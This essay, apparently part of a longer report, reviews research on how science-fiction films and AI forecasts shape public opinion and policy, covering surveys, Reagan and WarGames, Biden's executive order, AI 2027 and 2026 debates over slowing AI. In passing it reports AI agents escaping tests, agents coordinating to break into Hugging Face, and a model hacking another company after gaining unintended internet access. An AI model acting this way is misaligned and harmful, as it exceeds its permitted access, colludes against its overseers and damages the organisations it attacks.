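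Musk may have slightly more reason than other people to suspect that he is in a simulation. Bostrom's FAQ includes the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" If simulators cared mostly about famous people, they might simulate only those people in full and use simpler programs without experiences for everyone else. Famous people would then make up an unusually large share of the conscious people in simulations. Bostrom calls this reasoning murky, and it would hardly raise anyone's odds of being simulated to billions to one.

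## What science fiction does to public opinion

Commentators often claim that films about killer robots have made people afraid of AI. This could mean at least four things. Films might frighten people, convince them that machines will probably take over, change which laws they support, or make disasters easier to picture than good outcomes. Any of these can happen without the others. Many people are afraid of flying although they know their plane will almost certainly land safely, and people can picture a zombie outbreak in detail without wanting the government to prepare for one.

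Researchers have looked for all four effects, mostly through surveys and interviews. They have found little evidence that films scared the general public into opposing AI, and more evidence that people draw on images from films when they think about it.

### Fear

In their 2019 survey *Scary Robots*, Cave and colleagues asked British adults how they felt about four hopes and four fears for AI. People were more excited than concerned about only two of them, AI making life easier and AI extending life. The other two hopes, smarter weapons and a perfect artificial friend, worried people more than they excited them, even though the survey presented them as benefits. So people seem to feel uneasy about AI even without a frightening story.

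The survey cannot show where the unease came from, because nobody knows how the respondents would have felt if they had grown up without the stories. A quarter of them thought that AI meant robots. Films may have given them that idea, but factory robots and toys may have done so too.

When Americans say what AI brings to mind, few of them mention a film. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, put the question to a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 and sorted the answers:

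| First thing that came to mind | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Science and technology in general, such as "robots" or "computers" | 48% |
| Dangers, such as surveillance, job losses or a takeover | 13% |
| Science fiction | 11% |
| Particular products and uses, such as Alexa or self-driving cars | 9% |
| Benefits | 9% |

Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. These figures may understate the influence of films, since some of the 554 people who mentioned robots could have been thinking of one from a film. But people who often watched science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous, only more likely to mention science fiction. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention dangers and also more likely to mention benefits.

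In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev tested whether descriptions of AI could change people's feelings about it. Participants read about AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box, a danger that cannot be contained once released. Apart from some increase in positive emotions, the descriptions had no discernible effect on what people felt or thought about AI. Participants' comments suggested that they understood AI partly through the threatening computers and killer robots they knew from entertainment. Perhaps the descriptions had so little effect because people had already seen so many such images.

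### Belief in a takeover

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people believe what they see in films. It surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, using quotas to roughly match the population in age, education and gender. When asked to tick the things AI can do, 624 people (51%) chose "replace human jobs" and only 228 (19%) chose "take over the world".

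The survey also asked where people got their information about AI, and 560 named entertainment. They were no more likely than the rest to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news, by a similar amount. This comparison relies on people knowing where their ideas came from, which they may not.

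Nader and colleagues did find differences between people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts. The last two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer about their own feelings.

| Belief | Among people who found portrayals realistic | Among people who found them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
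| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| "I could have affection for an AI" | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The people who trusted films most were the most optimistic about AI, which suggests that films don't mainly teach people to fear it. They were probably optimistic in part because "AI in entertainment" includes many pleasant machines. Respondents most often associated AI with helpful robots, ahead of killer robots. Only 35% considered the *Terminator* series realistic, while more than half said so of *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

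The five-point difference in the first row is weak evidence that films make people believe in a takeover. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant link, but with 455 people in one column and 175 in the other, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The belief could also come first, because people who already expect machines to take over have good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

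For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024 and 2025. Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought the films contained a little truth that the writers had greatly exaggerated to keep people watching.

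The students generally put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away and considered even those only partly feasible. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because such a machine wouldn't necessarily take over. If the students were wrong, it was hardly because they believed films like *The Terminator* too readily. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

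A danger that people recognise from fiction could therefore seem less believable. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like film plots. Their interviews are consistent with this, but they didn't test it. They could have done so by describing the same danger to two groups and mentioning Skynet to only one.

### Support for a ban on killer robots

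The best-known experiment on policy is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. In a 2018 study, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether this works. They summarise the study on the political science website Good Authority.

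A survey experiment asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, varying both the order of the questions and whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Half of the sample gave their opinion of the weapons after saying which of a list of science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half gave their opinion first. If being reminded of *The Terminator* turns people against autonomous weapons, the half who saw the list first should have been more opposed.

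Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. This is good evidence against a large effect, but the test could have missed a small one. If 500 people in each half answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly divided, a gap of up to six percentage points between the halves could be due to chance. Reading a list of titles is also a much weaker stimulus than watching a two-hour film.

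Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen many of the science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than people who had seen few, and that the difference was larger when they saw the list of films first. They found this only among the most devoted viewers, a small part of the population. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining in their own words why they opposed the weapons. Instead, they raised moral objections, such as to letting a machine decide whom to kill, or doubted that the weapons would work as intended. Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the public's opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons.

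The order of the questions is the more informative part of the result about devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter decided who saw the list first, so personality or politics can't explain a difference between fans who saw it first and fans who saw it last. The difference suggests that thinking about films affects some people's answers. But dividing a sample into smaller groups gives researchers more chances to find a difference by luck, and this result would be more convincing if somebody had repeated the experiment with a sample of fans.

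### Why viewing habits can't settle the matter

The finding that heavy viewers are more opposed doesn't by itself show that films changed their minds. People choose what to watch, and their existing opinions of machines may affect the choice.

For example, suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 distrust machines. Half of them watch a lot of robot films because they like seeing their suspicions confirmed, but only a quarter of the other 800 do. The town then has 300 heavy viewers, of whom 100 (33%) distrust machines. Of the other 700 people, 100 (14%) do. A survey would show that heavy viewers were more than twice as likely to distrust machines, even though no film had changed anyone's opinion.

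Other characteristics can affect both how much science fiction people watch and what they think of AI. Nader and colleagues found that men and younger people were more optimistic about AI. If these groups also watch more science fiction, films could appear to make people like AI even if they had no effect, and any small increase in fear that films caused could be hidden. Researchers can adjust for age and gender, but not for characteristics they haven't measured.

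Another problem, which adjusting can't fix, is that almost nobody has avoided these stories. A comparison between people who watch many robot films and people who watch few can show at most the effect of the *extra* films. It reveals little about how the stories have affected everybody. One of the Budapest students told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it". Others knew the plots from jokes on the internet. A story that reaches viewers and non-viewers alike could change both groups' opinions a great deal and still leave no difference between them.

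Brewer and colleagues dealt with part of the first problem by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020, about six months after the first interviews. They measured support for AI by averaging answers, on a five-point scale, to questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it altogether. Then they checked whether people's viewing habits in March predicted how their support had changed by the autumn. Someone who had always disliked machines and watched films for that reason would have been just as negative in March, so that dislike wouldn't count as a change.

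On average, watching science fiction did not predict any change in support, but following technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than people who hardly followed it. Most news about AI in 2020 was favourable, with 55% of stories from that period presenting AI as progress and 33% as a danger.

An average of zero can conceal opposite effects, and Brewer and colleagues found signs of this. In their results, the link between watching science fiction and changing one's mind depended on what else a person did:

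| Follows technology news | Talks about technology with others | Change in support for each step up in science fiction viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.20 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.07 |
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.02 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.25 |

A "step" means, for example, going from watching a few times a month to a few times a week. These are extreme cases calculated from the published model, and probably few people discuss technology every day but rarely read about it. The pattern still makes sense if people use other information to decide what a film means. People who read cheerful news may remember the helpful robots, while people who talk about technology with friends may be reminded of the frightening ones. If so, the same films could have a more negative effect in 2026, when much of the news is about AI agents escaping from tests.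 This is a guess, because nobody has repeated the study.

Brewer and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by some of them in 2021, that supports this explanation. Participants saw a picture of either a menacing AI, such as Skynet, or a friendly helper robot, with a description of AI as either progress or a Pandora's box. Support was highest when a friendly robot accompanied the hopeful description and lowest when a menacing AI accompanied the alarming one. So film images may matter mostly when they agree with what people are told. This is compatible with Young and Carpenter's results, since a list of film titles alone includes no message for the films to agree with.

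### Four countries

Comparing countries with different films is another way to look for an influence on policy. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, through the polling company YouGov. They asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced people's thinking about whether to regulate real ones. In India 57% said yes, compared with 51% in the United States and 39% in France. In Japan, 51% of respondents were unsure.

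These figures are much higher than expected from the experiments. But when Bode and colleagues asked people to explain how fiction had influenced them, 42% of Americans, 50% of Indians, 58% of the French and 76% of the Japanese said they didn't know. Many of the others said AI weapons need regulation but didn't mention any fiction. One of the clearer explanations came from a French respondent, who said the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had shown why there should be laws against the misuse of AI by people as well as by machines.

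People find it hard to know what shaped their opinions, and the question invited them to say that fiction had. Fiction may also have given them an example of an opinion they already held. Bode and colleagues make no claim about cause. They read the answers for meaning instead of analysing them statistically, and they say they can't judge how much popular culture affects attitudes to regulation. In India, 15% of replies to the request for an explanation were unusable, including passages copied from websites and some text that an AI had apparently written.

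Frightening films don't by themselves explain why opinion on autonomous weapons differs between countries. Indians were among the most familiar with the plots that Bode and colleagues described, and only 9% said that none had influenced their thinking. Yet India was the only country in which a majority supported autonomous weapons in a 2020 poll by the company Ipsos, with 56% in favour. Japan produced the friendly robots Astro Boy and Doraemon, but 59% of Japanese respondents to the same poll opposed the weapons. Several Japanese respondents to Bode and colleagues' survey objected to war itself, an attitude with deep roots in Japan's history since 1945. A country's history and military situation could easily affect opinion more than films do.

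In all four countries, people knew the plot in which AI makes their own military stronger better than any other, including the machine uprising. When they wrote about their worries, many described unreliable machines or bad people misusing good ones. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator "might be less influential than widely assumed".

### The imagination gap

Films seem to influence what people can picture more than what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter asked 60 students to imagine a very negative future with AI and robots and then a positive one, and told them to ignore how likely each was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students really expected. This let them distinguish students who could describe a robot war from those who expected one.

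Students easily imagined negative futures. They described people running from burning cities, machines ruling as dictators, and humans with nothing left to do, as in the film *WALL-E*. Many first pictured something from *The Terminator*. About a third used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest, like the student whose whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

When the students turned to good futures, most became brief and vague. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes. One imagined a house that runs itself, much as a robot vacuum cleaner does. These futures usually kept society as it is, with fewer chores, whereas in the bad ones society collapsed or was completely reorganised. The students could think of hardly any films that showed a good future, and more than half said that the negative future was easier to talk about.

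Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think it arises because science fiction provides ready-made plots for disaster but very few for success. Because many of the students wanted to be hopeful, Vicsek and Pinter think they lacked stories of success to draw on. One student complained that without positive utopias, people will keep adapting to whatever technology arrives instead of developing technology for a future they want.

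Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. This shows that people draw on the genre even when they think they don't, but mentioning a film doesn't mean that it shaped their opinion. A person may say "like the Matrix" because it is quicker than describing a world in which machines keep people in pods.

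I think the gap is real, but its cause is less certain. Disasters might be easier to describe than happiness, whatever films people have seen. Far more people can describe the punishments in Dante's *Inferno*, written centuries before film, than anything that happens in his *Paradiso*. To show that science fiction causes the gap, researchers would need to compare these students with people who had seen few such stories, or give some students hopeful stories and check whether the good futures they described became more detailed. The sample is also small, and the students were all young and lived in one city.

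The later interviews suggest that the stories matter less once people have experience with real AI. In 2021 and 2022, the students had used little AI beyond digital assistants such as Siri, which several didn't consider real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas. By 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation, unfair decisions and jobs. Some thought using AI had shown that the films were exaggerated, while others found the films more believable now that a machine could hold a conversation. Using AI still hadn't given most of the students a detailed picture of a good future.

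Vicsek and Pinter worry that this is bad for democracy, because people who can't describe a future they want will struggle to campaign for one. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. When AI experts tried this in an earlier study, they produced fairly rich descriptions of how AI could support wellbeing, nature and justice. It is unknown whether backcasting would help the general public, or whether the imagination gap has affected any political decision.

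### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics complain that dramatic stories take attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Several of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that talk of superintelligence and human extinction, though important, may distract from more pressing problems. One pointed out that thought experiments about AGI are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Vicsek and Pinter agree, and see some support in their interviews with students, who described disasters that were nearly all about conscious machines and uprisings and seldom about biased software.

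The interviews are weak evidence for this because Vicsek and Pinter asked for a *very* negative distant future. Someone who describes a robot war in response may still worry more about losing their job next year.

In three experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how worried people were about different risks. If the complaint were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have been less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

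In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards. The experiments are considerably better evidence than the interviews.

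But the result applies to how worried individuals are, and people can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another. Newspapers, however, have limited space, and parliaments have limited time. An extinction story could push a story about biased software off the front page even if every reader remained equally concerned about both. We also can't infer the effect of years of headlines from the effect of reading a few. The result is strong evidence against the claim that the *public* has lost sight of present harms, but it doesn't test whether journalists or lawmakers have.

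### Opinion in September 2026

In a September 2026 poll, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk of the disaster that the films depict. Of those polled, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the poll, which the research firm Public First conducted online for Politico among 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September.

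It isn't clear how much fear this represents, because a "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. The 17% are also hard to interpret. *Poll* (2026), published by the conservative American outlet The Blaze, reports that they believe AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, but respondents may have meant only that it almost certainly *could*. The answer was equally common among Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters.

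The poll also offered a choice between two policies. One was to pause AI development because AI is already "good enough" and going further is risky. The other was to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know | 22% | 13% | 16% |

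The preference for a pause is too large to be a sampling accident, since the margin of error for the whole sample is 2.2 points. The preference is much smaller among Trump voters. At least 15% of all adults saw at least a moderate risk but didn't choose a pause, since 63% saw such a risk and only 48% wanted one.

A CBS News poll published on 18 September gives a somewhat milder impression. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Harming people is much less extreme than destroying humanity, and people can worry about something they consider unlikely. In Politico's poll, people who wanted slower progress had to choose between a pause and carrying on, or say "don't know", so some of the 48% may have wanted less than a full stop. CBS News also found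 optimism about scientific advances alongside concern about jobs.

We can't tell from either poll how much of this concern comes from fiction. Politico's poll took place just after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, and after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before. Even people who had never seen a film about robots would have had plenty of reasons to answer "moderate" or "significant". About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

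*The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't by itself explain why public worry changes from year to year. It might still affect how people interpret the news, if images and messages reinforce each other as they did in the 2021 experiment. To find out, pollsters could describe the Hugging Face incident to everyone in a sample and add a reference to Skynet for a random half. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of adding the reference, but not the effect that forty years of such films had already had on both groups.

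## How forecasts and stories reach lawmakers and AI developers

Showing that a film changed a whole population's opinions is hard, but its effect on one president can sometimes be traced because his staff remember what he said. The evidence varies in strength, so a film or forecast counts here as a stated motive if someone involved said it led to a decision, and as a plausible influence if the person in charge knew it and then acted on a similar danger. If it only resembles a policy or shares a name with it, the connection may be a coincidence.

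### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new video games breaks into an American military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing after he wants to stop, and nearly launches real missiles. Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* recounts that on 8 June he put down his notes at a White House meeting and described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen the film.

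Both articles take their account of the meeting from the journalist Fred Kaplan. According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Officials wrote memos and studies for fifteen months, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

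The film was a stated motive for the inquiry, but Reagan presumably signed the directive because Vessey found that the computers were not secure. *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a post on a discussion site, says that the script drew on advice from Willis Ware, an engineer who had worried about network security for decades. If so, *WarGames* brought a specialist's concern to Reagan, who could act on it.

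Reagan asked whether people could break into computers, and the inquiry that followed was also about break-ins. He doesn't seem to have been interested in the film's other danger, a machine that won't stop.

### Terminators in the Pentagon

Three months before that meeting, Reagan had proposed using lasers in space to defend against Soviet missiles. Journalists soon called the plan "Star Wars", but the nickname is no evidence that the film inspired the plan, since other people came up with it afterwards. The connection between the film and the plan may be a coincidence.

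Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives better examples of science fiction in military planning. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American military officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill, and what America's adversaries would do with such machines. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people, even if those decisions are bad.

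Reynolds calls such references "rhetorical repertoires", stock images that officials use to explain what is at stake. He worries that they encourage an arms race, because nobody wants to face an enemy's Terminators without having their own. He also thinks they distract from duller systems that already matter more, such as software that sorts surveillance data and helps officers choose targets.

The quotations show that officials used the film to explain a problem, but not that they got the problem from it. Work would have had good reason to worry about faster enemy weapons even without *The Terminator*. The film plausibly influenced how officials argued, but there is little evidence that it affected what they bought. It also doesn't favour one policy, since campaigners use killer robots as a reason to ban autonomous weapons, while Work used them as a reason to ask how America could keep up.

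### A film made to change policy

The Future of Life Institute made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with Stuart Russell to influence governments, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people, including politicians and students, and kill them with small explosive charges.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* do exactly what their owners want, so the film is not an uprising story. The institute could make such a frightening film and still complain about pictures of the Terminator in articles about its work because it objected to the public fearing the wrong danger.

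The film's makers stated their motive openly, but its effect is harder to establish. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had begun more than four years earlier, and governments were already discussing autonomous weapons. Eight years after the film, they still hadn't agreed on a treaty. *Slaughterbots* probably brought the campaign some attention, but its influence on any government's position is at most plausible.

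### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. He had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) reported two days later that the film had "helped inspire" the order.

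That is more than Biden's staff had said. The story comes from *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report by Boak and O'Brien (2023). Bruce Reed, an aide who watched the film with Biden, told them that if the president wasn't worried before, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. "Plenty more" implies that Biden was already concerned.

Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the order. Biden's cabinet discussed AI twice, as did his science advisers. In June, a month before the film opened, he met campaigners in San Francisco. Reed said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could copy a voice from three seconds of sound. These demonstrations led him to prioritise labelling material made by AI.

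The film is therefore a plausible but small influence. It may have made Biden more worried, but he had already been working on the subject for months, and at least one important part of the order has a better-documented origin. The film became more important with each retelling partly because a president watching a Tom Cruise film makes a livelier article than one meeting his science advisers.

### *AI 2027* as a political document

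*AI 2027* is presented as a forecast but reads in places like a thriller. It follows an invented American company whose models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of its research. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States and China race each other and the AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and some people stay in charge. The story lets a politician see which decision the authors think matters, which is harder to find in a table of probabilities.

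Vice President JD Vance apparently read *AI 2027* within two months of its publication. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a columnist at the New York Times, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but Douthat had just published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, so there is little doubt which paper he meant.

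In *AI #117*, Zvi quotes Vance at length. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, though "not like the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Zvi generously reads this as an opening bid, meaning that Vance would accept a pause if it was necessary and China joined in.

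Three months earlier, Vance had sounded much less worried. He told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by an American law firm. It is tempting to credit *AI 2027* with the change, but there are reasons for doubt:

- Douthat raised the subject of a pause, and Vance only answered.
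- Competition with China was a standard concern in Washington long before *AI 2027*.
- Vance said he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy, which is nearly the opposite of what the scenario predicts.
- He spoke at greater length about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, which he had discussed with the Pope that day.

*AI 2027* is a plausible influence on what Vance was willing to discuss. Nobody has traced a decision to it.

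### Calling a danger "science fiction"

Officials and companies also mention science fiction to make a danger seem unreal. In 2022 Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, was fed up with discussions of conscious and superintelligent machines. Reynolds quotes her complaint that "focusing on these sci-fi issues only perpetuates the collective panic" while people neglect the actual risks. Four years later, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows that the label "sci-fi" is a poor way to tell dangers that will stay imaginary from those a few years away, although her point about present harms was reasonable and, as far as anyone knows, the agents were neither conscious nor superintelligent.

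Military officers asking for money have also had to deal with the view that AI is science fiction. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, then in charge of AI at the American defence department, told Congress that AI remained "science fiction" to anyone who hadn't used it, and that "we have to have people believe it's real". He wanted to convince lawmakers that AI was useful, but AI safety researchers face the same problem when they warn about its dangers, because they too have to persuade people who think that something they first saw in a film can't be real.

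### The dispute over slowing down

In autumn 2026 American politicians and company heads argued about whether to slow the development of AI. They mostly appealed to incidents, forecasts and competition with other countries rather than to films, which suggests that films may not have much influence on policy.

Senator Bernie Sanders relied on incidents involving AI systems to argue for a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Executives and others who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that Sanders introduced the idea by quoting messages between the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, including "We should obey collective."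 According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), his office also cited cases at Anthropic and at Meta, where a model hacked another company after a mistake in its test gave it internet access.

The messages sound like a film script, which is probably part of why Sanders chose them, but he didn't need to mention a film because the agents had really written them. He also cited the companies' own warnings, arguing that it is irresponsible to let the companies go further if their leaders admit that they are losing control. The incidents and the warnings are both stated motives for the bill.

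Some of Sen. Bernie Sanders's supporters work at the AI companies he wants to restrain. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Neither gave a date, and the argument for a ban doesn't depend on one, since someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could still want it banned, though less urgently.

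The bill's effect depends on how it defines superintelligence. MeriTalk quotes a summary that defines it as any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. GovAI defines AGI in almost the same way. Anyone who thinks AGI has already arrived should therefore expect the bill to ban some existing models, whereas under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence it might not affect any for years.

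In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei also argues from what is happening now, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He does use fiction in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but not to describe the danger. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He then turns to evidence, such as the improvement of models that could barely write a line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

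President Donald Trump rejected a ban because he thinks America should lead the AI race, The Blaze reports. His position also relies on a forecast that somebody will win the race and that coming second would be worse than whatever might go wrong. He hasn't opposed all oversight. In June he signed an order that lets developers voluntarily show the government their models before release, and he later announced plans for an "AI Force", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

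Vance took his imagery from religion. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he used the phrase on a Christian podcast after the host asked him about the end times. Films may still have affected how all these people imagine AI, as they did with the students in Budapest. But nothing in these statements suggests that anyone wanted to slow AI down because of a film, or speed it up because they thought a film was silly.

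### Predictions that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because the people who build and fund AI are listening. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

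Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises about a technology influence its development. A standard example is Moore's law, which began in 1965 as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chip companies came to use it as a timetable. Each company expected its rivals to keep pace, so it spent what it needed to do the same.

Forecasts of human-level AI could work the same way. Suppose human-level AI is 14 years away at the present pace and would arrive in 2040, but a famous researcher predicts 2033. Investors and students believe the forecast, and their money and work double the pace. The remaining research then takes seven years, and human-level AI arrives in 2033 only because people believed the forecast.

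Extra money doesn't always help, though. If the field lacks a basic idea, twice as many researchers may not find it twice as fast. A failed promise can also drive money away, as early AI researchers found in the 1970s, so an overconfident date could delay AGI.

A forecast about a rival can start a race. Imagine two countries, each deciding whether to pause or race. A country gets 3 points if both pause, 0 if it pauses alone, and 2 if it races, whatever the other does. If it thinks the other will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* points on average, so it should pause only if *p* is above two thirds. Suppose one country's leaders hear that the other will never pause, and their estimate of *p* falls from 80% to 50%. They race, the other country notices and races too, and the prediction comes true even though both countries would have preferred a joint pause.

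The result depends on the invented scores. If racing against a country that has paused were worth 4 points, each side would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, and only an enforceable agreement would help. Vance's answer about China is consistent with both sets of scores, so it is hard to say whether better information about China's intentions would change American policy.

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, companies and governments spent enormous sums correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the warnings had been exaggerated. The best evidence for exaggeration was that countries that had done much less also had few problems.

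No such comparison is possible if a warning about AI makes every developer more careful. Suppose experts correctly estimate a 20% chance of a disaster, and precautions then reduce it to 2%. There is now a 98% chance that nothing happens and the experts look foolish. If there had never been any danger, the chance of nothing happening would have been 100%. These two figures are so close that the lack of a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether the experts were right.

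Someone who wants people to prepare may also choose which date to emphasise. Demis Hassabis may have done so. According to Tom's Guide, he said that some of his urgent language was meant to move governments, but the article only paraphrases him and doesn't specify which statements he meant. Emphasising an early date needn't be dishonest. A person who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033 can truthfully tell a minister that it could arrive by 2028, and the minister may need to hear that, because preparing late could be much worse than preparing early. But a listener who takes 2028 as the most likely date has misunderstood the forecast. Giving both dates would make an interview less exciting, but it would avoid this problem.

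### Who gains from a frightening forecast?

Many people suspect that AI companies predict wonders and disasters because both are good for business. Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (2026), an article by the researchers who interviewed the students in Budapest, explains how this could work. A company that says its product may endanger civilisation also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which can attract investment and give the company's leaders political influence and a reputation as experts. Strict regulation might also help the largest companies if smaller ones can't afford to comply.

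Quartz makes a similar charge against Amodei. In January 2026 he published an essay about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase it uses twelve times. According to Quartz, the essay reads partly as a "positioning statement", because Amodei heads a leading AI company and was warning about the trillions of dollars at stake in AI.

Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming, and who concedes where he might be wrong. She doesn't accept the charge that he is protecting his market position. Her view is a judgement of his character, which is hard to check for people who have never met him. It also doesn't fully answer the charge, because a sincere warning can still be profitable.

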